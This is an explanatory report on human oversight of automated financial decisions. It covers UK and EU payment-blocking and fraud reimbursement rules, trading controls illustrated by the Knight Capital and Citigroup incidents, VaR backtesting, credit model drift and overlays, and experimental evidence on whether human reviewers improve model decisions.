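Talking to the customer may matter more than the analyst's judgement of the file. Respondents to the FCA's consultation pointed out that a customer who trusts a fraudster may pay through another bank if the first refuses. The FCA confirmed that staff are allowed to try to dissuade customers from making such payments, and expects banks will probably need a phone line or branch staff to handle customers' questions.

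The power covers sterling payments within the UK, but not card payments initiated by the recipient. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that it will not apply. A bank receiving suspicious money has a narrower option. It is not liable for withholding the money if releasing it would break money-laundering or terrorism law, or if its responsible officer cannot establish in time whether it would, for reasons outside the bank's control.

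### The EU's planned rules on blocking payments

The EU is replacing its general payments law with a new Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), a trade-press report from early December, says that Parliament's economic committee backed the text by 45 votes to two and that the full Parliament was provisionally due to vote on 14 December. If the EU publishes the regulation between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main fraud rules will apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

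A compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026 would require the payer's bank and the recipient's bank to monitor payments for fraud. The payer's bank would have to check a payment before executing it, in real time for instant transfers, and refuse it under certain conditions. The recipient's bank would have to check it before releasing the money. It could reject or return a payment if it had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and would have to do so if it had "strong, consistent and undisputed evidence" and no other explanation was plausible.

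For an instant transfer, the recipient's bank would have to report its refusal within ten seconds of the order, which is too little time for anyone to weigh alternative explanations. The duty to refuse will therefore probably apply mainly to accounts that staff have already investigated, such as one that another victim reported that morning. Under this part of the EU text, software would act on conclusions that people reached earlier, whereas the UK gives people up to four business days to examine a payment.

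### Who pays for mistakes

A bank can combine four designs, which differ in who bears the cost when the system is wrong.

| Design | What people do | Cost of a missed fraud | Cost of stopping a legitimate payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block, later human release | Staff examine blocked payments and complaints | The defrauded customer, unless she has a right to a refund | Mainly the customer, whose payment is late or fails |
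| Delay for doubtful payments | Staff question the customer and the other bank | The defrauded customer, unless she has a right to a refund | In the UK, the bank pays interest and charges; the customer bears other losses |
| Customer warning | Staff write the warnings, but the customer decides | Often the customer, since ignoring a warning may weaken her claim | Usually trivial, unless she abandons a genuine payment |
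| Review afterwards, with recovery | Staff trace and freeze the money | The customer or the banks, for whatever staff cannot recover | None for the payer, but an innocent recipient may have money frozen |

Automatic blocking suits card payments because customers can usually correct a mistaken block in seconds. Once a bank rejects an instant transfer, an analyst cannot release it, so the customer has to send it again. British banks prevented £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026, almost two and a half times the amount criminals stole through such fraud, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026). Judging whether the banks set their thresholds well would also require the number of genuine payments they refused.

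Delays make more sense for large, unusual transfers, though British banks must compensate customers for only some of the resulting losses. If a held payment makes a customer late on a credit card bill, her bank must cover the late fee, but it owes nothing for an investment she missed. The EU's position has been less clear. According to Mondaq, the preamble of a June 2025 Council draft freed banks from liability for justified delays, but the article on liability did not repeat this.

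Warnings are inexpensive and let the customer decide, but they rely on the judgement of the person the fraudster is deceiving. Many warnings are also about genuine payments, and someone who has seen 20 of these will probably ignore the next one. A bank that can avoid a refund by showing a warning has a reason to show too many.

A review after an instant transfer has settled is too late to stop that transfer, but many frauds involve a series of payments. Victims of romance scams can make around ten payments on average before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association (reported in LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year*, 2026). An analyst who examines the first payment the next day could still prevent most of the others.

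### How liability moves the threshold

A bank that considered only its own costs would block a payment when the expected fraud loss it must bear exceeds the expected cost of wrongly blocking. If L is the amount, s the share of a fraud loss that the bank bears and c the bank's cost of a wrong block, it blocks when the probability of fraud is above:

threshold = c / (c + s × L)

Suppose a payment is £1,000 and wrongly blocking it costs the bank £20 in staff time and lost business. If the customer bears all fraud losses, the threshold, meaning the probability of fraud above which blocking saves the bank money, is 100%, so the bank never blocks. The threshold falls to 3.8% if the bank bears half the losses and to 2% if it bears them all.

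Making a bank more liable for fraud can lead it to set its threshold too low. Suppose a wrong block also costs the customer £30 in inconvenience. If the threshold reflects everyone's costs, the bank should block payments with more than a 4.8% chance of fraud. A bank that must refund every fraud but owes nothing for wrong blocks would stop many payments that it should let through. Making it pay for the harm its wrong blocks cause would correct this, and the British rule on interest and charges does so to a small extent.

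Liability also determines how much human review is worth paying for. Suppose a review costs £10 and always gives the right answer. A bank that bears half the loss should let a payment through if the probability of fraud is below 2%, review it between 2% and 50%, and block it automatically above 50%. If the bank bears the whole loss, it should start reviewing at 1%. Low scores are much more common than high ones, so this change could easily double the number of payments staff must review.

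### Reimbursement in the UK

Britain has made banks more liable for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Reimbursement followed a voluntary code until 7 October 2024, when banks became required to reimburse eligible victims unless the victim was grossly negligent. According to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025), the sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the bank that opened the fraudster's account also has a reason to watch it. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters in June, called the UK the only country to mandate reimbursement for APP fraud and said the rules were under review.

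The EU's planned refund right is narrower. It covers consumers deceived by a fraudster impersonating their bank, provided they promptly tell the bank and the police. To refuse a refund for gross negligence, the bank must prove that the consumer was grossly negligent. The Paypers notes that the right excludes investment scams, romance scams and fraudsters posing as police officers. A bank that considered only its own costs would therefore have more reason to stop bank-impersonation scams than these others. The Council's April text partly counters this by requiring a full refund when a bank fails to carry out its fraud monitoring.

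The British rules cap reimbursement at £85,000 and let banks deduct an excess of up to £100, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). A £90 scam may therefore cost the banks nothing, and any loss beyond the first £85,000 gives them no further financial reason to intervene.

The most recent figures come from UK Finance:

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| APP fraud losses | £576.4 million (up 19%) | £316 million (up 22%) |
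| Cases | 248,070 (up 7%) | 138,345 (up 25%) |
| Money returned to victims | £354.3 million (61%) | £205.7 million (65%) |

LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026) gives the full-year figures, which cover more kinds of payment and account than the mandatory reimbursement rules do. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives a first-year reimbursement rate of 88% for losses within the rules. The rules don't cover transfers to foreign accounts. Which? reports that losses on international payments nearly doubled, from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024. Most of that period came before the new rules, so the rules can't explain the rise, but these victims are much less likely to get their money back.

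Whether the rules have reduced fraud is disputed. On 1 July 2026, the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced them, published an evaluation it had commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) and LBC both present £73 million a year as the fall in fraud. But the evaluation, as quoted by LBC, describes a net benefit to consumers from better reimbursement and reduced fraud together, so the fall in fraud alone may be smaller.

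UK Finance's rising totals do not directly contradict this. The evaluation counted frauds by the date of the payment, while UK Finance counts them by the date the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 total includes some older scams. Banks also have an interest in showing that reimbursement does not stop fraud, because they pay the reimbursements and want technology companies to contribute.

Losses from purchase scams rose by 20% in 2025 and by 24% in the first half of 2026. Late claims are a less convincing explanation for this rise, since buyers usually notice fairly soon that their goods have not arrived. Losses might have risen more without the rules, and the prospect of a refund may have encouraged more victims to report small losses. But the increase suggests that making banks liable has not been enough to stop fraud from rising.

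## Risk models and trading controls in volatile markets

People have even less time to intervene in automated trading than in instant payments. Software can send hundreds of orders a second, and a firm that trades with its own money bears the losses itself. Volatile markets make oversight harder because trading systems can lose money faster than people can react, risk models are applied to conditions absent from the data behind them, and alerts surge when the staff who handle them are busiest. Automatic limits can contain much of the damage from a runaway system, but people still have to read the alerts and judge whether a model fits the market.

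### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

A pre-trade limit is a software check on an order before it reaches an exchange. Some limits are hard blocks, which an individual trader cannot override, and others are soft blocks, which the trader can dismiss. A kill switch acts later, when orders are already in the market.

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) has applied since July 2011 to brokers and dealers that send orders directly to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Each firm must regularly review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

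The EU's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The text that the European Commission (2016) adopted specifies individual controls in more detail:

| Control | What the software must do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Price collars | Block or cancel orders outside set price ranges | The ranges |
| Maximum order value and volume | Keep uncommonly large orders out of the market | The limits |
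| Message limit | Stop an excessive number of new, changed and cancelled orders | The limit |
| Execution throttle | Disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions | When to switch it back on |
| Real-time alerts | Notify staff within five seconds of a relevant event | How to respond |
| Kill functionality | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | When to use it |

A firm may submit an order that its pre-trade controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it. A trader under pressure to complete an order therefore needs agreement from someone under less pressure.

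Firms cannot avoid the EU's algorithmic trading rules by having a trader approve each order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets authority, explains that trading is still algorithmic if software has determined the timing, price, quantity or any other aspect of an order except where to send it.

Kill switches cancel open orders but do not undo completed trades, so the firm keeps the positions it has already taken. Stopping a system before it has finished hedging (taking positions that offset the risk of others) can also leave a bank exposed. The EU rules therefore require firms to be able to shut a system down without creating disorderly trading, and to have other arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions.

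### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a brokerage, not a bank, and handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software malfunctioned, and the company lost more than $460 million. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

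The router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted executed shares to stop Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with this setting on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the code that would have stopped it had been moved.

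Knight's router sent millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, resulting in more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in unwanted short positions (shares it had sold without owning them).

Staff at Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The emails came at just over one a minute, slowly enough to read, but nobody was responsible for acting on them.

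After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display account limits or send automatic alerts, and it became inaccurate when trading was heavy. It also had no link to the router, so exceeding a limit did not stop orders. Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this router.

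The technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused them to run Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in a serious incident, and that its staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

This was a failure of conventional software and its installation, not of AI. A second technician checking the installation or an automatic limit on the firm's total position could have prevented it. Once the orders had started, the most useful human decision would have been to disconnect the router before trying to understand the fault. On the rough assumption that losses accumulated evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

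Knight also had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

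On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. The software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader missed the mistake because the one field they checked happened to display the figure they expected, −58,000,000 for a sale of $58 million. The field should have shown the basket's value, but a data feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of minus 1 instead of about $7,684. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

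The order system then opened a single window containing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of British banks and large investment firms, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

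One soft block applied to the whole basket and should have warned about its total value. Because market data was missing, it displayed only a message that the system could not find the value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation window that showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

The mistaken orders passed through several automatic controls:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
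|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading software spread its orders over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trade was cancelled at 9:10, about 14 minutes after the orders began. A broad index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

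A person made a typing mistake, and the software controls that could have stopped it were missing or badly set. Neither machine learning nor any other form of AI caused the incident. The most important missing control was a hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. That was 69 times the order the trader intended and less than a hundredth of the one the system created, so even a limit that high would have stopped the mistake without interfering with ordinary business.

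The hard block on individual shares was less useful because its limit was $2 billion per order, while the mistaken orders averaged about $1.3 billion. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days later and soon added a $4 billion block for whole baskets in London.

The trader had formal control throughout, and approved the order twice after seeing warnings. But the warning window made it much easier to override every warning than to find the one that mattered. Traders had also learned to expect the window. After a minor incident in November 2020, another trader on the desk said it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, internal auditors had found that nobody checked whether traders' soft-block overrides were appropriate, and warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market.

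Monitoring overrides would have shown how routinely traders dismissed the warnings, though it would not have stopped this order. A bank could then remove the warnings that nearly always prove harmless, group those with a common cause, and turn the most serious into hard blocks. For Citigroup's order, one line giving the basket's total value and its ratio to the desk's usual order would have been more useful than 711 lines about individual shares.

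### When alerts multiply

Citigroup had two teams that could have alerted the trader. The team that normally monitored internal orders was on scheduled leave, so another desk was covering for it. That desk received 284 alerts in six seconds about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, calling other trading desks and reading news reports to find the cause. It did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders, although alerts about those orders were available on its monitoring system.

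The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts the team should have received, so they did not see how large the problem was. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by checking a separate risk system, which showed a rapidly growing short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of about $1.1 billion. A person stopped the orders in response to one plainly wrong figure, not to hundreds of alerts.

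When volatility rises, the number of alerts can rise much faster. Suppose a bank monitors 10,000 shares and raises an alert when a share's daily price change exceeds three standard deviations (a measure of how much daily price changes usually vary). If price changes followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of shares would cross this limit on an ordinary day, producing 27 alerts. If volatility doubled, the same limit would be only 1.5 standard deviations, and 13.4% of shares would cross it, producing about 1,340 alerts, or 50 times as many. Extreme price moves are more common than a normal distribution predicts, so the actual increase would probably be smaller, but a team that was already fully occupied would have no time for the extra alerts.

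If a bank loosens the limit when volatility rises, it can end up with a control that is still on its list but almost never triggers once the market calms down. In the example, doubling the limit along with volatility would bring alerts back to 27 a day. Once volatility returned to its earlier level, the same limit would be six standard deviations, and a normal distribution would produce a larger move only about once in 500 million observations.

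At Citigroup, one control suspended trading in a share after its price had moved by a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised this limit from 5% to 15% because markets had become more volatile at the start of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed it again until after the mistaken order in May 2022, when the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% limit within four days.

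Raising the limit in March 2020 may have been reasonable, because a limit that suspends half of all orders prevents a bank from hedging when it most needs to. The mistake was leaving the emergency setting in place without an end date. A bank can avoid this by making any loosened limit expire after, say, two weeks unless someone outside the trading desk renews it.

Banks can also reduce the number of alerts without loosening any controls, by combining alerts that share a cause and ranking the rest. Citigroup's system lacked this ranking in May 2018, when staff worked through rejected orders one by one regardless of their value. A client wanted to buy and sell the same large block of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for being too big, but staff saw only the rejected purchase in time and resubmitted part of it without the matching sale. The price jumped and then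 fell back the next morning, costing the bank $2.7 million.

A lack of alerts can also mislead staff. In May 2021, Citigroup's software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, and more than a million in total before staff stopped it. The control that should have detected duplicate orders raised no alerts because a bug had disabled it. Planting test orders that should trigger each control would expose this kind of failure, just as planted cases test analysts.

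The EU rules require firms to test their trading systems every year at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. If those months were calm, the test volumes may be lower than those in a crisis. The tests must also cover the procedures for monitoring and responding to alerts, but the two tests that the rules specify measure volumes. Passing them is little evidence that employees could respond to all the alerts they would receive in a crisis.

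ESMA and national supervisors reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms had such controls, but that practices often differed and were not always robust. One result of the review was ESMA's guidance of February 2026, which Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* interprets as requiring firms to support their limits with quantitative evidence and test them regularly against real trading data. For Citigroup's 15% limit, this would have meant checking how often it had been triggered in the previous quarter and what a tighter limit would have caught.

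Britain's FCA examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money, rather than banks, in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The weaknesses it found included unclear ownership of trade controls and under-resourced surveillance teams, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. Unclear ownership matters particularly in a crisis, because a limit is easily loosened or forgotten when nobody is responsible for it.

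### Value at risk and its backtest

Pre-trade limits control individual orders, but banks also need to know how much their whole portfolio could lose. Value at risk, or VaR, estimates this from past price changes. A simple method takes the price changes from each of the last 250 trading days, calculates how much today's portfolio would gain or lose from each day's changes, and sorts the results. The 99% one-day VaR, which losses should exceed on 1% of days, is roughly the third-largest of these losses. If the three largest are $19 million, $16 million and $12 million, VaR is about $12 million.

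The bank can lose more than this figure. On the worst 1% of days, the loss could be $13 million or $300 million, and the calculation would give much the same result.

To test the model, the bank compares each day's VaR with the next day's actual result. A loss larger than VaR is an exception. At 99% confidence, a correct model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. If exceptions are independent, the probability of exactly k is:

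P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding the probabilities for zero to four exceptions gives about 89%, so a correct model still produces five or more exceptions about 11% of the time.

The international Basel rules for bank capital sort models into green, yellow and red zones by their number of exceptions. The next table compares a correct model, where losses exceed VaR on 1% of days, with one that understates risk, where they exceed it on 2% of days.

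| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance with a correct model | Chance with the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | About 0.03% | 3% |

Ten exceptions are very strong evidence against a model, but a green result is only weak evidence for it, since the faulty model gets one 44% of the time. People's judgement matters most in the yellow zone. Many good models and many bad ones have five exceptions, so a bank would often be wrong if it automatically rejected them all or always blamed bad luck.

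These probabilities are also correct only if an exception on Monday does not make one on Tuesday more likely, but in volatile markets it usually does. After the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, the S&P 500 share index fell by 4.8% one day and 6.0% the next. The announcement would have caused two exceptions for an investor in that index with a VaR of 2.3%, nearly as many as expected in a normal year.

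Exceptions also cluster because a model that gives 250 days equal weight reacts slowly. Suppose daily price changes follow a normal distribution, and their standard deviation suddenly doubles from 1% to 2%. The old VaR of 2.33% is now only 1.17 standard deviations from zero, so losses exceed it on about 12% of days. Over the first 20 trading days, before VaR has adjusted much, the bank should expect about 2.4 exceptions. When those turbulent days leave the 250-day window a year later, VaR can drop abruptly even if the market is no safer.

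Risk managers first need to find out which positions caused a cluster of losses above VaR. The cause may be a wrong price in a database, which requires correcting the data, or a product that the model represents badly, which requires changing the model. The size of the losses also matters, since six that barely exceeded VaR are less worrying than two that were five times as large. If a general rise in volatility explains the cluster, risk managers can give recent days more weight or temporarily add a margin to VaR.

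When markets become volatile, a risk model that reacts quickly can raise its estimate of a trading desk's risk above the desk's limit, forcing the desk to sell while prices are falling. If many banks sell for the same reason, they push prices down further. A manager might therefore have good grounds to raise the limit for a few days. But traders have an interest in blaming every breach on a rare event, so someone who does not depend on their profits should decide whether to raise the limit and record what would change that decision.

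### Credit models that drift

A credit model can also go out of date, but the bank usually takes much longer to notice. Model drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when current conditions differ from those in the data used to build a model. Sometimes the applicants change, for example when a bank starts advertising to students. In other cases, similar applicants begin to behave differently. A borrower with a score of 700 might have a 2% chance of default when interest rates are low and a 3% chance after her mortgage payments rise.

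Many banks check for changes among applicants with the population stability index. They divide scores into bands and compare each band's current share of applicants, a, with its share when they built the model, e:

index = sum of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose 20%, 60% and 20% of applicants used to fall into the low, middle and high score bands, and the shares are now 30%, 55% and 15%. The three bands add about 0.041, 0.004 and 0.014 to the population stability index, which totals 0.059. By a common rule of thumb, a figure under 0.1 indicates little change. But the index doesn't use repayment data, so it would be zero if every borrower's chance of default doubled while the scores stayed the same.

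The bank must wait for borrowers to miss payments before it can detect that kind of drift. If it counts a loan as defaulted after three missed monthly payments, it cannot observe a default on a new loan for at least three months, and a reliable comparison may take a year. Staff who collect debts or speak to struggling customers may notice a change sooner, which is one reason to include them in model reviews.

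The pandemic was a particularly hard case for the many models that used unemployment to predict defaults. Unemployment rose sharply in 2020, but defaults did not rise as the models predicted, because governments supported incomes and banks let borrowers postpone payments. Retraining a model on those months could have made it worse, because it might have learned that mass unemployment does not lead to defaults, when government support was the reason people kept paying.

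### Overlays, and what they can hide

When people think a model is wrong but cannot quickly rebuild it, they may use an overlay, a judgement-based adjustment to its output across a whole portfolio. Suppose a model estimates that a bank will lose $100 million on its business loans. If managers believe the model does not reflect a sudden rise in energy prices, they might set aside an extra $30 million.

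Overlays, which are manual adjustments to a model's estimates, became common during the pandemic, and banks later used them for risks such as inflation and energy costs that their models had little data on. Supervisors have generally accepted overlays for such risks but object to vague ones. In 2024 the European Central Bank criticised banks that added a lump sum to their total provisions without identifying which borrowers had become riskier. A better overlay for energy costs would raise the estimated chance of default for bakeries and steelmakers but not for accounting firms.

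Overlays can hide a failing model. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, managers add an overlay of 1 percentage point, and 3% default, the bank's total estimate is correct. The model underestimated defaults by a third, but nobody sees a bad result that would justify the cost of replacing it. After several years, the bank may depend on managers' estimates while still reporting that it uses a tested model.

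An overlay on provisions also leaves lending decisions unchanged unless the bank adjusts those separately. In this example, the bank would set aside enough money for its existing loans but could still approve and price new ones as if only 2% of borrowers would default.

Refusing to use overlays would be worse if the bank then knowingly reported a figure that was too low. The bank can keep the benefit of overlays and reduce their risk by recording the model's estimate and the overlay separately, then comparing each with what happened. Here, the comparison would show that managers had corrected the total well and that the model needed repair. The bank should also record the evidence for the overlay, its expiry date, and how large it may grow or how long it may last before developers must rebuild the model.

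## Whether human reviewers improve automated decisions

A bank that records a model's estimate and its managers' overlay separately can later check which was closer to the actual outcome. Reviews of individual payments, loans and alerts are harder to judge, because the bank often never learns the right answer. The best evidence comes from experiments with lenders and fraud analysts, and it is mixed. People can improve automated decisions when they have information the model lacks and are free to use it. When they work from the same data as the model, they often do worse than the model alone.

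### The argument for human review

The argument for human review holds only if reviewers have information that the model lacks, notice its errors, and act on what they notice. If reviewers have useful information about half of the model's errors, notice half of those, and act on half of what they notice, they correct only one error in eight.

Reviewers must also leave the model's correct decisions alone. If a is the share of cases the model gets right, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, then:

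change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × w

If a model is right about 90 loans in 100, reviewers who correct four of its ten errors but overturn five of its 90 correct decisions leave the bank with 89 correct decisions, one fewer than without review. To break even, they must correct errors at nine times the rate at which they overturn correct decisions. If the model is right 99% of the time, the ratio rises to 99, so a reviewer who improved on an old model's decisions may make a better model's decisions worse. This calculation treats all errors as equally costly. A bank that fears missed fraud more than delayed payments would accept more wrong overrides.

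### What lenders know that a model does not

The clearest evidence that people can add information comes from *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), a field experiment with 428 lenders. The lenders were trade creditors (companies that let business customers pay later for goods) rather than banks. All used credit scores from Credit2B, whose neural network predicted whether borrowers would pay on time and recommended a credit limit for each.

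In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Their departures from the model rose by 18% more than the control group's. They lent no more in total, but made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's.

Nearly all of this gain came from private companies that had no social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media, and it worsened payment performance for borrowers with many competing lenders. However, lenders with the slider also reported a 68% larger increase in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales.

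The experiment compared more human discretion with less, not people with a machine. Even before it began, the amounts lent differed from the recommended limits by an average of 62%. The researchers counted payments up to 30 days late as defaults, a much milder event than a default on a bank loan. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The results describe a model from 2018, so a current one might already use some of the information that gave these lenders their advantage.

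*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for small-business loans in China. It uses records from a fintech company whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more profit when decisions relied on soft information, such as an impression of the owner, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the research, the company let people decide alone until 2020, let the model decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and then brought the loan officers back. Its managers presumably saw some benefit in bringing them back, but comparing profits across these periods would prove little because the economy also changed.

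*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than those approved by human underwriters. The algorithm and the underwriters performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones, which banks usually refer to people. The experiment did not test underwriters who review an algorithm's output, and they might have done better.

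The experiments suggest that ambiguity alone is a poor reason to send an application to a loan officer. She also needs information that the model lacks, or a way to get it, such as calling the applicant. HIIG, a German research institute that studied credit lending, goes further and considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases.

### Fraud analysts, scores and explanations

Fraud analysts often see much the same data as the model, which makes its errors harder to notice. Software companies have tried to help by adding explanations, typically a list of the features that raised or lowered the score.

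In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested three popular ways of producing such lists. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 purchases from an online retailer, half of them fraudulent. All had scores in the middle range, where the retailer's machine-learning model was least certain. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the score, and finally an explanation as well.

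In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate doubtful purchases to a senior colleague, and included 500 purchases in each of seven groups.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Fraud caught, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
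|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 60 seconds | 77% | 49% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 45 seconds | 82% | 49% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 43–50 seconds | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 seconds |

In the 2021 study, seeing the score reduced the analysts' accuracy to chance level. In the 2022 study, the score made analysts faster, and also more accurate, mainly because they refused fewer legitimate purchases. Adding explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions, and lists of random or irrelevant features worked about as well as genuine explanations. But analysts were more confident with genuine explanations, feeling sure of up to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone.

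In the 2022 study, the share of fraud that reviewers caught was about ten percentage points lower when they had explanations. This difference was not statistically significant, but each group contained only about 75 frauds, so the study could easily have missed a real decline. Reviewers in both studies also saw the information in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results.

Neither study included a group in which the model decided alone. Accuracy would have been a misleading measure for that comparison anyway, because approving every purchase in 2022 would have been 85% accurate, better than any group of reviews. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured lost revenue, including future business from customers wrongly refused. Under their cost assumptions, and if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, approving everything would have lost about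 13% of possible revenue and refusing everything 20%. The analysts did better than both, losing 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, but a well-chosen score threshold might have matched them at no labour cost.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may assume that the software has detected something she missed, or stop looking once she has its answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

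The opposite tendency, often called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. This was the main problem in the largest experiment with financial staff, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Of these, 705 worked in banking and the rest in human resources.

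Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The bankers decided whom to lend to, and their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had repaid in an earlier game with small sums of money. One group decided alone. Another received advice from a "generic" machine-learning model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

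Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but as a group they earned no more with a model than without one. The advice did affect whether they favoured men or women. They slightly favoured women without a model, neither with the fair model, and men with the generic one.

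The Commission's early account, *Fair decision making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024), emphasised that overseers largely ignored the advice. A later summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were equally likely to follow fair and unfair systems. Both descriptions fit the data. A reviewer can accept biased advice that matches her preferences and reject sound advice that does not. However, the choices were artificial, and a banker with a real customer and a full file might behave differently.

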